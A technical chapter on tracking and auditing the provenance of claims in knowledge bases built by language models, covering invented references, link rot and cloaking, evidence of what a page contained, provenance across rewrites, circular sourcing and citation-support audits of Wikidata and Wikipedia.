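Access to web search reduces the problem of invented URLs but does not eliminate it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems, all now old, on 100 research questions. They counted a URL as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved pages, had never saved it. By that definition, the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their URLs. The highest rate came from a research agent that supplied 113 URLs per question. The abstract gives a total of 53,090 URLs, but the counts for the ten systems add up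 to 23,269.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to chatbot conversations donated by 613 people and found that 1–2% of the cited URLs were invented. Some of these URLs came straight from the search results and may have been real pages that disappeared before anybody archived them, in which case both studies overstate the rate.

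Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool for checking links, and the share of URLs that did not open fell below 1% for all three. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. This helps people reading a chatbot's answer, but a working URL can still belong to a page that the model never read.

Invented references also reach the documents that an ingester collects. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to real publications. From the rise in unmatched references since chatbots arrived, they estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, projecting the last four months from the trend up to August. In biology preprints that they traced to a published version, 85.3% of the invented references were still there after publication. A *Lancet* study described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*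 (2026) found that one biomedical paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026. The study does not attribute every case to a language model, since paper mills and deliberate fraud can also produce fabricated references.

An ingester that fetches a paper will record the paper correctly, but a model can introduce an error by copying a reference out of the paper and presenting it as the source of a claim. Only documents that the ingester has fetched should count as sources, and a reference printed inside one is part of its content.

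A hoax article with fabricated references survived on Wikipedia for most of 2023. According to Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who look for machine-written text, the article on Amberlihisar appeared in January and passed the review for new drafts. Editors discovered in December that this Ottoman fortress in Trabzon was entirely fictional. The copy preserved at *List of hoaxes on Wikipedia/Amberlihisar* has 22 references. All of them give page numbers, some name real historians, and none shows a URL or an access date. A rule that accepts only fetched documents would have kept the article out, but not if it made an exception for printed books, because the hoax supplied titles, publishers and page numbers. Wikipedia has since adopted a speedy-deletion rule that covers articles with obviously invented sources, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood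 with new rapid deletion policy*.

Models can also damage references that they only have to copy. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes translations that swapped one source for another or based paragraphs on unrelated material.

The remedy is to have code supply the addresses instead of the model. The ingester passes each document to the model with its record number, and the model returns a claim and the record number of its source. Code then checks that the number was among those supplied and attaches the stored URL and date. The model can still pick the wrong document from the list, but it can't cite one that wasn't on it.

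Once a model has written references, checking them against a database works better than asking another model whether they look right. In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) built a test from 982 physics citations, many of them deliberately corrupted. Their program looked up each citation in scholarly databases, then had a model compare it with the record found. It classified 88.9% correctly, 5.7 percentage points more than the best model without that lookup. It still misclassified about one citation in nine, which is too many to let it delete references unsupervised.

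### What an auditor finds at the URL later

If an auditor opens the Corran address in September to check the March record, the institute may have replaced the report, or its website may block the auditor's program.

In the Wikimedia log, refusals were common even for recent citations. The tester took 300 edits that had added a reference to English Wikipedia in December 2025 and extracted both a claim and a URL from 251. When a program requested those URLs, 192 returned status 200, 46 returned an error in the 400 range and 13 gave no response. Most of the 46 errors were refusals, and five were missing pages. According to an estimate in a later log entry, another 10% or so only appeared to succeed, because the text was behind a paywall or needed a further click. The trial was small, and the program ran on a personal laptop and identified itself openly. Results also vary with the software, as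 seven of the 66 sources that a volunteer's tool had read refused the tester's program.

In Zhang's much larger sample, 25.7% of the cited sources refused the simple program. The automated browser received a 200 for 43.5% of all the pages that refused the simple program, though a 200 does not guarantee the article. Refusals aimed at AI companies' crawlers have become common since July 2025, when Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking such crawlers by default. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that almost seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers in the months that followed. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites often enforce their written rules for AI crawlers by refusing requests based on the name the crawler declares.

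Some bots now sign their requests cryptographically under Web Bot Auth, a scheme that *FP-Agent* (2026) describes as still emerging. A signature may help an honest ingester gain access to a site, but it only identifies the visitor and is not evidence of what the page contained.

A site can also admit every visitor but show them different content, a practice called cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) explains that the server can choose the content by the visitor's declared name or IP address, or by whether the visitor runs JavaScript. The motive may be innocent, such as showing local prices or sending programs a lighter page. An auditor with an ordinary browser in London may therefore see a page that the ingester in Frankfurt never received, on the same day and at the same URL, so the sample record includes the type of client and the location of the server. To check whether a site treats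 the ingester differently, an operator should compare articles as well as home pages, since *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) found that most of the differences between crawler set-ups appear only on later pages.

These failures can also mislead an automated audit. Zhang checked 6,156 pairs of claims and cited pages for silent drift, where a page still opens but its content has changed from what the citation relied on. The rate was 5.8% with error and robot-test pages removed, but 21.9% when every response with status 200 counted as content. An auditor who relied on the higher figure would have blamed publishers for changes they never made.

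### Keeping copies

A stored copy avoids most of this, and storage is cheap. At an average of two megabytes each, the Corran knowledge base's 2,000 pages take up four gigabytes, which costs about 8 cents a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte. If the ingester fetched every page daily and kept each version, a year's copies would take up about 1.5 terabytes and cost roughly $30 a month. The real total would be much lower, since the software can use the content hash to recognise an unchanged file and keep it only once.

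Copyright is a more serious obstacle. Copying a whole page generally requires the owner's permission unless an exception applies. In the European Union, a 2019 directive allows anyone with lawful access to copy works for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right, but they may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Research organisations have more freedom and may keep copies to verify their results. In the United States, whether an exception applies depends on fair use, which courts decide case by case. A copy that only auditors can open is easier to defend than a public mirror, since it doesn't compete with the original. The public entry can then display a short quotation, the URL and the date.

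Some operators may prefer to store only the passage that supports each claim, which reduces the legal risk but removes context, such as a footnote that excludes part-time staff. Keeping only the hash reduces the risk further. Nobody can reconstruct a page from its hash, but if the institute or an archive later produces a file, the operator can use the hash to check whether it is identical to the one the ingester received.

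Privacy law can require an operator to delete a stored copy. The copy may still contain names or readers' comments that the publisher has since removed from the page. Under the EU's data protection regulation, people can in many cases demand the erasure of their personal data, and an operator may not keep such data longer than its purpose requires. If the operator has to delete a copy, it can keep the record, with its hash and a note of when and why the copy was deleted.

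Most knowledge bases would probably do best to keep full copies under restricted access for as long as any claim depends on them. For pages that consist mainly of personal information, however, they may have to keep only a passage or a hash.

### What the record proves

Even with a stored copy, the record is only the ingester's statement that it retrieved those bytes from that address at that time. The operator could edit the copy to read 155 staff, compute a new hash and change the record to match. This rarely matters for internal audits, because the operator has no reason to cheat, but it does matter when the Corran Institute denies having published the figure or when a reader distrusts the operator.

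The encrypted connection cannot settle such a dispute, because it leaves no proof to show a third party. Most sites use TLS, the protocol behind "https". When a session opens, the server signs the first messages with the private key that belongs to its certificate, which lets the ingester verify that it has reached corran.example. The signature covers only these opening messages, which contain none of the report. The two sides then derive shared secret keys and use them to protect everything that follows, including the report. Because the ingester holds the same keys as the server, it could encrypt a made-up report that would pass every check, and a third party could not tell it from a real one.

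A content hash shows that a copy has not changed since somebody recorded the hash, so the hash needs to be somewhere the operator cannot quietly rewrite it. One option is a trusted timestamp. The operator sends the hash, but not the report itself, to an outside service called a timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result. The signature proves that the file existed by that time and has not changed since. It does not prove where the file came from, because an operator could have a forgery stamped in the same way. The proof depends on the authority's signature method staying secure, so records that must last for decades need a new stamp before the old method weakens.

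A third-party archive provides independent evidence of what a page contained. The ingester can submit the same URL to the Wayback Machine, which fetches the page with its own computers and displays the copy under its own date. If the two copies agree, anyone disputing the record would have to argue that both the operator and the archive were wrong. However, the site may refuse the archive's request or serve it a different version, and the archive sometimes removes pages at an owner's request.

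Publishers can also sign their own files. With C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, a file carries a signed statement that identifies the signer and can list how the file was made and edited. If the institute had signed its report this way, anyone could verify that the staff table on page 14 was the institute's, even in a copy from a mirror. The signature would not show that the file was at a given URL on 3 March. Publishers use C2PA mainly for images and video, so an ingester that reads articles will rarely find it. Many platforms also strip the statement from uploaded files.

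Notarised web sessions address the weakness of TLS. In TLSNotary, an open protocol, the ingester and an independent notary each hold only part of the session's secret keys and carry out the encryption together. The ingester therefore can't forge a response on its own, and the website needs no new software. The notary then signs a commitment to the session, and the ingester can reveal the report while hiding passwords or other private data. This gives a third party evidence that the server for corran.example sent those bytes during that session, provided the ingester and the notary did not collude. The joint computation is far slower than an ordinary download, so using it for every page is impractical.

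An operator can hash the list of each day's content hashes and have the result timestamped. One timestamp then covers all of that day's fetches at almost no cost. Archive requests and notarised sessions are worth the extra effort for claims that somebody is likely to dispute, such as an accusation against a named person.

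## Keeping each claim tied to its source through extraction and rewriting

Software turns the Corran Institute's annual report into the sentence about its staff by splitting the text into passages, extracting claims, merging them with claims from other documents and rewriting the page many times. This chain of steps from stored copies to a claim is the claim's lineage. If one step doesn't pass on the record number, the lineage breaks there, even though the fetch record still looks complete.

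### From a document to a claim

Programs split long documents to make them searchable and to send a model only the relevant parts. A staff table on page 14 may end up in one passage and its footnote about part-time staff in the next. The table's passage may also lack the institute's name and the year, if they appear only on the cover. Each passage therefore needs the document's record number, the passage's position in the document, and preferably the document's title and the nearest heading.

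To save money, the program may send the model ten passages in one request and receive a single list of claims. Unless the model returns a passage number with each claim, the program has to attach all ten passages to every claim or match claims to passages afterwards by guesswork.

Merging claims can cause two errors. Suppose another page states that the institute "employs about 140 people", and the program merges this with the existing claim to avoid storing it twice. If the program keeps only the first record, the claim loses its second source, and an operator who later withdraws the annual report may delete a claim that still had support. If the program merges claims that only look alike, such as 140 staff and 140 students, the merged claim gains a source that never supported it. A safe merge keeps every source link and the original wording of both claims.

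In an LLM wiki, an overview may summarise pages that are themselves summaries. An auditor then has to follow several links to reach the original source, and any page along the way may have changed since the model read it.

The problem predates language models. Buneman, Khanna and Tan warned in *Data Provenance* (2001), a set of lecture slides, that copying and transforming databases typically loses the record of where data came from. They also distinguished the provenance of data from that of a document.

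### One paragraph through three rewrites

The knowledge base's page on the Corran Institute starts with this paragraph, in which each letter stands for a fetch record. A is the 2025 annual report, B is the 2024 annual report, C is a press notice and D is a newspaper article.

> The Corran Institute had 140 staff at the end of 2025 (A). It had 125 a year earlier (B). In May 2025 it opened a second laboratory (C). The local newspaper reported that the laboratory cost twice its budget (D).

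An operator tells the model to shorten the page:

> The Corran Institute grew from 125 to 140 staff in 2025 (A). In May it opened a second laboratory (C), which reportedly cost twice its budget (D).

The sentence now cites A for the figure of 125, but the figure came from B. A's staff table has no column for the previous year.

A month later the ingester fetches a notice (E) in which a charity, the Marrow Foundation, announces a grant, and the model updates the page:

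> After opening a second laboratory, the Corran Institute grew by 12%, to 140 staff (A, C). The laboratory cost twice its budget (D). The Marrow Foundation has given the institute €3 million (E).

The 12% is correct, but the page no longer includes the 125 needed to check it. It also omits "reportedly", so the knowledge base now presents the newspaper's report as fact. "After" suggests that the laboratory caused the growth, which none of the sources stated.

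Finally, the model condenses the paragraph for an overview of research organisations:

> The Corran Institute expanded after the Marrow Foundation paid for a second laboratory, which cost twice its budget (E).

The statement about the cost is now attributed to E instead of D, although the foundation's notice mentions neither the laboratory nor its budget. The statement that the foundation paid for the laboratory never had a source; the model produced it by combining two neighbouring sentences.

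Every sentence in all four versions has a record, so a check for missing records would accept them all. Errors also accumulate with each rewrite. If a model keeps the right link for 98% of sentences each time, and nobody repairs the rest, 82% of sentences still have the right link after ten rewrites and 36% after fifty. A page rewritten daily would reach fifty rewrites in under two months.

Similar losses have occurred in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the AI company xAI launched in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), xAI's language model Grok generates and revises the articles and assembles their citations. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article about Monday was a 96% match for Wikipedia's but lacked its 22 references. The article's only attribution was a notice that it was adapted from Wikipedia. Grokipedia's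 entry on the "culminating point", a concept in military theory, cited the wrong chapter of Carl von Clausewitz's book.

A rewrite can also damage the history of a page. Grokipedia attached readers' suggested edits to the exact text they had highlighted. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) compares current edit logs with an archive from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. A mass rewrite on 14 March 2026 had apparently removed many of the highlighted passages. The log then showed accepted edits as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The archive lists ten approved edits from Grokipedia's launch week to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes.

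### Rewriting from claims

Links survive better if they attach to claim numbers and the model writes each new version from the stored claims instead of from the last version's prose. An error in one version then doesn't carry over into the next. For the first rewrite above, the exchange might look like this:

```
CLAIMS GIVEN TO THE MODEL
C-009412  The institute had 140 staff at the end of 2025.   (A)
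C-007731  The institute had 125 staff at the end of 2024.   (B)

SENTENCE RETURNED
text:     The Corran Institute grew from 125 to 140 staff in 2025.
claims:   C-009412, C-007731
dropped:  none
```

Ordinary code can check that each sentence lists at least one claim, that the model invented no claim numbers, and that every claim it received is either used or on the "dropped" list. The code can also check that each figure in a sentence appears in the claims listed for it. If the model had listed only C-009412, this check would have failed at "125". A calculated figure such as 12% needs a label and the numbers used to calculate it.

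These checks would not have caught the invented statement that the foundation paid for the laboratory, because it contains no number and the model could have listed genuine claims beside it. Some material is also hard to store as individual claims. A comparison of two schools of thought, unlike a staff count, may depend on how a whole page presents them. For such passages, the software can label the text as the model's synthesis and list everything the model read.

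### Where-provenance and why-provenance

*Why and Where*, a 2001 paper by Buneman, Khanna and Tan, defines two kinds of provenance for a database result. Where-provenance is the location or locations in the source from which a piece of data was extracted. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the result exists.

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, illustrate the difference with a travel portal. These are the rows that matter:

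| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Agencies | BayTours, telephone 415-1200 |
| t2 | Agencies | HarborCruz, telephone 831-3000 |
| t5 | Tours | BayTours, boat to Santa Cruz |
| t6 | Tours | BayTours, boat to Monterey |
| t7 | Tours | HarborCruz, boat to Monterey |

A user asks for the name and telephone number of every agency that offers boat tours. The answer includes BayTours, 415-1200. The where-provenance of the number is the telephone cell in row t1, which is the cell to correct if the number is wrong.

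The why-provenance of the BayTours result is {{t1, t5}, {t1, t6}}. Each inner set is a witness, a group of rows that is enough to produce the result. The result requires the agency's own row (t1) and either boat tour (t5 or t6), so deleting one tour leaves BayTours in the answer. An older definition, called lineage, would give the single set {t1, t5, t6}, which includes every row that contributed but does not show that t5 and t6 are alternatives.

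In the sample record for the Corran claim, the field "location: page 14, table 'Staff'" is where-provenance. A list of links from a claim to its fetch records is only a lineage in the older sense. If an operator withdraws one of five sources, the list doesn't show whether the claim is still supported. Adding a group number to each link fixes this, because all the links in a group are needed together, and any one group is enough to support the claim.

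### Provenance polynomials

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) represents such groups as algebraic expressions called provenance polynomials, in which each source is a variable. Multiplication means that a result needs both sources, and addition means that either is enough. A semiring is any system of values in which addition and multiplication follow the usual rules, though subtraction and division may be impossible.

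Take the claim that the Corran Institute's staff grew by 12% in 2025. The annual report for 2025 (*s*₁) gives 140 staff, and the report for 2024 (*s*₂) gives 125. Together they yield 12%. A page on a funder's website (*s*₃) states the 12% outright. The polynomial is

$$s_1 s_2 + s_3$$

Setting a source's variable to 0 and leaving the others at 1 shows whether a claim is still supported without that source. Removing the funder's page gives 1·1 + 0 = 1, so the two reports still support the claim. Removing the 2025 report as well gives 0·1 + 0 = 0, so the claim is no longer supported.

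Now suppose that somebody reads the funder's page closely and finds that it reprints the foreword of the 2025 report, which also mentions the 12%. The funder's page is then a copy of *s*₁, and the polynomial becomes

$$s_1 s_2 + s_1$$

Removing *s*₁ alone now gives 0·1 + 0 = 0, which leaves the claim unsupported. Before the discovery, the claim would still have had support after the withdrawal of any single source. Counting derivations would not have revealed the change, since setting every variable to 1 gives 2 in both cases.

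Green and his co-authors showed that calculations for probabilistic databases follow the same general method. If each source has a 0.9 probability of being sound, independently of the others, the probability that at least one derivation rests entirely on sound sources is 1 − (1 − 0.81)(1 − 0.9) = 0.981. If the funder's page is a copy, the probability is only 0.9, because everything depends on the 2025 report.

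A processing step can have a variable too. If one version of the extraction model (*m*) produced every link, the expression becomes *m*(*s*₁*s*₂ + *s*₃). A fault in that version puts the claim in doubt no matter how many sources support it.

### Why the algebra fits a language model only roughly

A database can compute the polynomial while it answers a query, because each operation has a fixed rule. Matching rows from two tables multiplies their variables, and combining alternative ways to derive the same result adds them. The polynomial depends somewhat on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues give two queries that always return the same rows but attach different polynomials to them, *t* and *t*² + *t*·*t*′. Both have the same smallest witnesses, so the answer to "what can I remove?" does not change.

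No such rules are available when a language model synthesizes sources. The operator sees only the input and output text. A model given two annual reports and the funder's page may have calculated the 12%, copied it from one of them or reproduced it from its training data, and the sentence would look the same in each case.

The algebra also assumes that extra material never removes a result. That holds for the boat-tour query, because adding another tour to the table can't make BayTours disappear from the answer. But a model may change its answer when it sees an irrelevant paragraph. To measure how often this happens, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, took passages just long enough to produce an answer, added random sentences from the same document and asked again. On average, the answer stayed the same for 88% to 94%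 of the longer passages, depending on the model, so the algebra is a useful approximation for this kind of question.

Searching for the smallest input that gives the same answer works less well for averages, rankings and statements about absence. In an example from Lin and colleagues, such a search on the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 may return just 3, which is useless as evidence. Likewise, "the largest institute in the region" depends on every other institute there, and a newly fetched page about a bigger one would overturn it.

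### Testing whether the cited passage reproduces the answer

Since nobody can follow the model's calculation, Lin and colleagues test its citations by running it again. They call a passage verifiable provenance if the same model returns an equivalent answer when given only that passage and the same question.

They first tested what models do unaided, using 500 question-document pairs from each of five collections covering scientific papers, Wikipedia, legal contracts and medical research. A model received a question, its answer and a document with numbered sentences, and listed the sentences that supported the answer. The researchers then asked the question again with only those sentences.

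The listed sentences failed to reproduce the answer in about 26% of cases for GPT-4o, 35% for GPT-4o-mini and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. Only the Gemini figure is close to the failure rate of roughly half that Lin and colleagues give in their summary. All three models are old, and current ones may well do better. Choosing sentences by their similarity to the question was no more reliable. Even when the program kept the most similar 10% of the text, it reproduced 49% to 78% of the answers, depending on the collection.

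Their remedy, BLIP, searches for a passage that meets the test. It divides the document into 20 blocks, ranks them by similarity to the question and answer, and adds them in that order until the model gives the original answer again. If the first blocks are not enough, it switches to a halving search. It then deletes sentences in batches that double in size as long as the answer stays the same, and stops when removing any remaining sentence would change the answer. Deleting sentences one at a time from the whole document also works, but on the scientific papers it took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as the original question.

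The passages that BLIP returns always reproduce the answer, because the program rejects any that don't. In the recommended set-up, they made up about 3% to 11% of the document, and finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question. In tests on questions about tables where the correct supporting rows were known, BLIP found exactly those rows for at least 96% of the questions, compared with 58% to 83% for the models on their own.

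Eight people then rated the usefulness of passages from police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents. They gave BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5, against 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity. The study was small, with three questions per document, but the gap is large.

BLIP would take about 22 hours to process the Corran knowledge base's 10,000 claims at 8 seconds a claim, or less with several running at once. If the documents were as long as the scientific papers in the test, this would cost under $20 at the GPT-4o-mini price that Lin and colleagues quote, and more with a stronger model.

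A passage can pass the test without supporting the answer. For example, if a model gives 2012 as a paper's publication date, BLIP may return a bibliography entry for a different paper from 2012. If the original answer is wrong, BLIP finds the text that reproduces the mistake. If the model learned the answer in training, it may give that answer with no passage at all. The test also covers only one request to one model. Lin and colleagues leave chains of requests to future work, so an operator using BLIP on a page that has been rewritten many times should test each claim against its original document.

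### Circular sourcing

Circular sourcing occurs when a knowledge base treats its own output, or text derived from it, as new evidence. Suppose the extraction model misreads 140 staff in the Corran table as 410. A blogger copies 410 from the knowledge base, and a machine-written business directory copies the blog. The ingester fetches both pages and records each one correctly. The knowledge base now lists three URLs for 410 and only one for 140, which another page still gives, so a program that settles conflicts by counting URLs will keep the error.

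Circular sourcing can also happen within a single knowledge base. If a model files its answer back into the wiki and later reads that page as a source, it counts its own earlier output as independent evidence.

Wikipedia editors call the process citogenesis and keep a list of incidents. *The New Yorker* described a well-known case in 2014. In 2008, a student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers repeated it, and the article later cited one of them as the source. Wikipedia keeps every version of its articles, so an investigator could see that the nickname appeared in the article before the newspaper used it.

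Grokipedia, a machine-written encyclopedia, had 885,279 entries at launch, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025), and its landing page listed over 6 million by August 2026. Many of the early articles were copied from Wikipedia, so a claim in both may well have only one source. *What did Elon change?* also found that Grokipedia cites twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but that a lower share of them are reliable. It cites the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cites neither. These numbers are tiny for a work of that size, but they show that citing more sources doesn't remove the need to choose them carefully.

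Chatbots have begun to cite Grokipedia in turn. For The Verge's report *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* (Hart, 2026), the marketing-software company Ahrefs counted citations in its own tests:

| Service | Prompts tested | Answers citing Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.6 million | 263,000 |
| Gemini | 9.5 million | 8,600 |
| Copilot | 14 million | 7,700 |
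| Google AI Overviews | 120 million | 567 |
| Perplexity | 14 million | 2 |

Grokipedia appeared in about 2% of the ChatGPT answers, and English Wikipedia in about 21%. Another firm, Profound, put Grokipedia's daily share of all ChatGPT citations at 0.01% to 0.02%. The firms measure different things and probably sample different questions, so the true share in ordinary use is uncertain. By March 2026, Ahrefs had found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia and roughly 25 million of Wikipedia across several AI systems, according to DiResta and Robertson.

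The totals are small, but Hart notes that chatbots often cite Grokipedia for niche and obscure questions, where an ingester is least likely to find a second source that exposes a mistake. ChatGPT also often lists Grokipedia among the first sources for an answer. Hart calls Grokipedia's own sourcing "potentially circular", which is fair because the counts show that text can pass from one machine-written work into another, but not that a particular error has returned to the work it came from.

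Training creates a slower version of the same loop. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training a model on another model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources to the first. Two models that give the same figure for the Corran Institute may therefore have learned it from the same page.

### Recognising copied sources

Comparing content hashes is the cheapest check, but changing a single word defeats even a hash of the extracted text.

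To detect near-copies, a program can break each text into runs of, say, five consecutive words, then divide the number of runs the texts share by the total number of distinct runs across them. "The institute had 140 staff at the end of 2025" contains six such runs. "The institute had 140 staff at the end of last year" contains seven, and the two sentences share five. Together they contain eight distinct runs, so the overlap is 5/8, or about 63%. But "At the close of 2025, 140 people worked for the institute" shares no runs with either sentence. Language models often paraphrase like this, and translation also removes the overlap.

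Comparing meanings instead of words would catch the paraphrase, but it would also match the reports of two reporters who had each counted the staff independently, because true statements about the same fact resemble each other. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. If two pages both swap the same digits and give the number of staff as 104, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third. The same applies to an unusual rounding or an invented nickname.

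Even a near-perfect match doesn't show who copied whom. Publication dates help, but a site may change them or leave them out. Text comparison also doesn't reveal when two newspapers interviewed the same press officer and wrote separate articles from the same figure.

An operator can prevent the simplest cases of circular sourcing by blocking the knowledge base's own domain and its known mirrors as sources. Pages that cite the knowledge base should not count as evidence for its claims, and neither should machine-written encyclopedias, although an ingester can follow their references to the original documents. Comparing dates also helps. If the figure 410 entered the knowledge base in March and every other page with that figure first appeared in April or later, somebody should look for its origin before treating those pages as confirmation.

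For the remaining cases, each fetch record can have an "origin" field that names the earliest known source of the material. The annual report, the funder's reprint and the mirror would then have three URLs but one origin, and the software would count them as one source. If nobody has established the origin, the field should contain "unknown", and the software should not count the page as independent support.

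## Checking whether the recorded source supports the claim

A claim can have a complete fetch record, an intact link and a known origin, and still misstate the page it cites. To find such claims, an auditor has to ask five questions about each one:

1. Is the record complete?
2. Does the stored copy exist?
3. Is the cited passage in the copy?
4. Does the passage support the claim?
5. Is the source fit to rely on?

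Code can answer the first three questions for a whole knowledge base with very little computation, but the other two require reading by a person or a language model.

### One claim through the audit

For the claim that the Corran Institute has 140 staff, a database query confirms that the source, URL, retrieval date and location fields are filled in, but it doesn't check whether the report supports the claim. The claim would still pass if the model had written 410 staff or cited a page about the institute's buildings.

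Next, a program recomputes the stored PDF's content hash. If the file is missing or the hash differs, the claim may still be right, but the auditor needs another copy to verify it, perhaps from a backup or a web archive.

The program then looks for the passage. This works best if the extraction model had to quote the words it relied on. In *GraphRAGProv* (2026), a system that turns text into a graph of statements, the model supplies a quotation for each part of a statement, and ordinary code searches the source for its exact position. If the code can't find a quotation, it prompts the model to correct it. A quotation that still has no match does not count as exact evidence. The search should ignore line breaks and differences in quotation marks, or it will reject good quotations.

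After finding the relevant words in a source, a checker still has to interpret them. In an example from *GraphRAGProv*, a model is given the sentence "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director" and records his nationality as Lebanese. This is an easy inference, since the sentence doesn't contain the word "nationality" but clearly implies it, while other inferences are harder. If a footnote to the Corran table says that the 140 include 22 part-time staff, the table supports "140 staff", contradicts "140 full-time staff" and does not address "140 researchers".

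An auditor should record claims that the source contradicts separately from claims that it doesn't address, as *LLMPEDIA* (2026) does in its audit of an encyclopedia that a language model wrote from memory. A contradicted claim probably needs a correction. An unaddressed claim may be true but linked to the wrong record, and the right page may already be in the store. A third verdict, "could not check", is for pages that the auditor can't open or understand.

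How reliable a source is depends on the claim. An institute's own report is a good source for its number of staff but a poor one for the claim that it leads its field.

### Wikidata's references

Researchers have twice tested Wikidata's references for support and fitness. In *Provenance Information in a Collaborative Knowledge Graph*, Piscopo, Kaffee and colleagues (2017) took 2,586 English-language references with external links from the October 2016 version of the database. Online workers, paid 8 cents a time, opened the cited page and looked for the statement's subject, property and value. Five workers judged each reference, which counted as relevant if most of them found that the page supported the statement.

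The researchers had the workers classify each source's author and publisher, and then applied Wikidata's own policy, which counts government agencies as authoritative but not online shops. They did not ask the workers whether they trusted a source, because people tend to find web pages credible.

About 67% of the references were relevant, 64% were authoritative and 61% were both. Of the references people added, 90% were relevant. For references bots added, the article's text gives 43.8% and one of its tables gives 30.3%. A separate breakdown by relevance and authority adds up to 43.6%, so 43.8% is probably right.

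Piscopo and colleagues suggest that a single link may explain the bots' poor result. The link, to a US census file, accounted for 512 references, a fifth of the sample, and by the time of the study it redirected to a page without the data. If bots added all 512, about 78% of their other references were relevant, and leaving the 512 out cuts the difference between bots and people from 46 percentage points to 12. The bots had relied on 36 web domains and the people on 295, so one broken source could affect a much larger share of the bots' references.

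The sample also left out two biology databases that accounted for 1.45 million of the 1.63 million external references, nearly all added by one bot. The figure for bots therefore covers only a small part of what bots had contributed.

*Assessing the Quality of Sources in Wikidata Across Languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with 2,310 references from April 2020, 385 in each of six languages. Scripts compared the values where a link led to a database's machine-readable output, and paid workers judged most of the rest. This time 91.7% of the references were relevant and 67% were authoritative.

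The rise from 67% to 92% doesn't show that Wikidata's references improved. Amaral and colleagues sampled only links that loaded, which excluded about 13% of those they tried. Counting the excluded links as failures would lower the share of relevant references from 92% to roughly 80%. The researchers also kept the large biology databases that the earlier study had removed, and did not separate bots from people.

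Their more useful finding for a designer is that references with an explicit URL were relevant 90% of the time, while those that only named a source under "stated in" were relevant 26% of the time. For the latter, the researchers had to use the source's official website, which often didn't show the fact. The figure is therefore low mainly because a reader can't get from a publisher's name to the right page. References to Wikipedia were relevant 98% of the time, but Wikidata's policy does not accept Wikipedia as an authority. Heavy use of Wikipedia is the main reason only 52% of the Japanese references were authoritative, compared with 95% of the Dutch ones.

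### Articles written by language models

The most detailed check of AI-written encyclopedia text comes from Wiki Education, an organisation that brings students and other newcomers to Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes how staff ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178, and about half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking those articles against their sources.

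Only 7% of the flagged articles contained invented references, fewer than expected. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification because they cited a real, relevant-looking source for information that was not in it. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Checking only that each source exists would have passed about 93% of these articles.

These results probably overstate the problem for a well-built knowledge base. The newcomers pasted text from the chatbots of 2022 to 2025, whereas an extraction model works from the fetched document. The staff reported no comparable check of the articles that Pangram didn't flag, so the review doesn't show how much worse the AI-written articles were.

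Ordinary Wikipedia articles also fail this test fairly often. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) examined biographies of 1,485 people and found that the accessible sources did not support 26.5% of the cited claims in the body of the articles. An old, small model, GPT-4o-mini, made the judgements. On a pilot set of 160 claims, the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about how well the evidence supported each claim. This rate is per claim and Wiki Education's is per article, so the two aren't directly comparable, but an auditor shouldn't assume that human editors' failure rate would be near zero.

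Walden and colleagues also tried to trace claims in the articles' introductions back to a source. The body of the article did not support 19.3% of them. For 82%, the supporting sentences in the body had no citation, so the claims could not be traced any further. Overview pages in an LLM wiki have the same structure as these introductions, and an audit that samples only detailed pages would miss the same problems in them.

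When the AI detector Pangram flags text in a live article, Wiki Education now removes the text and asks the contributor to quote the source paragraph that supports each claim. *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, its mid-2026 update, says that a flag is only a reason to look more closely and that staff have no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Asking for quotations would work in any knowledge base. The detector would not help where a model writes every page, because it would flag all of them.

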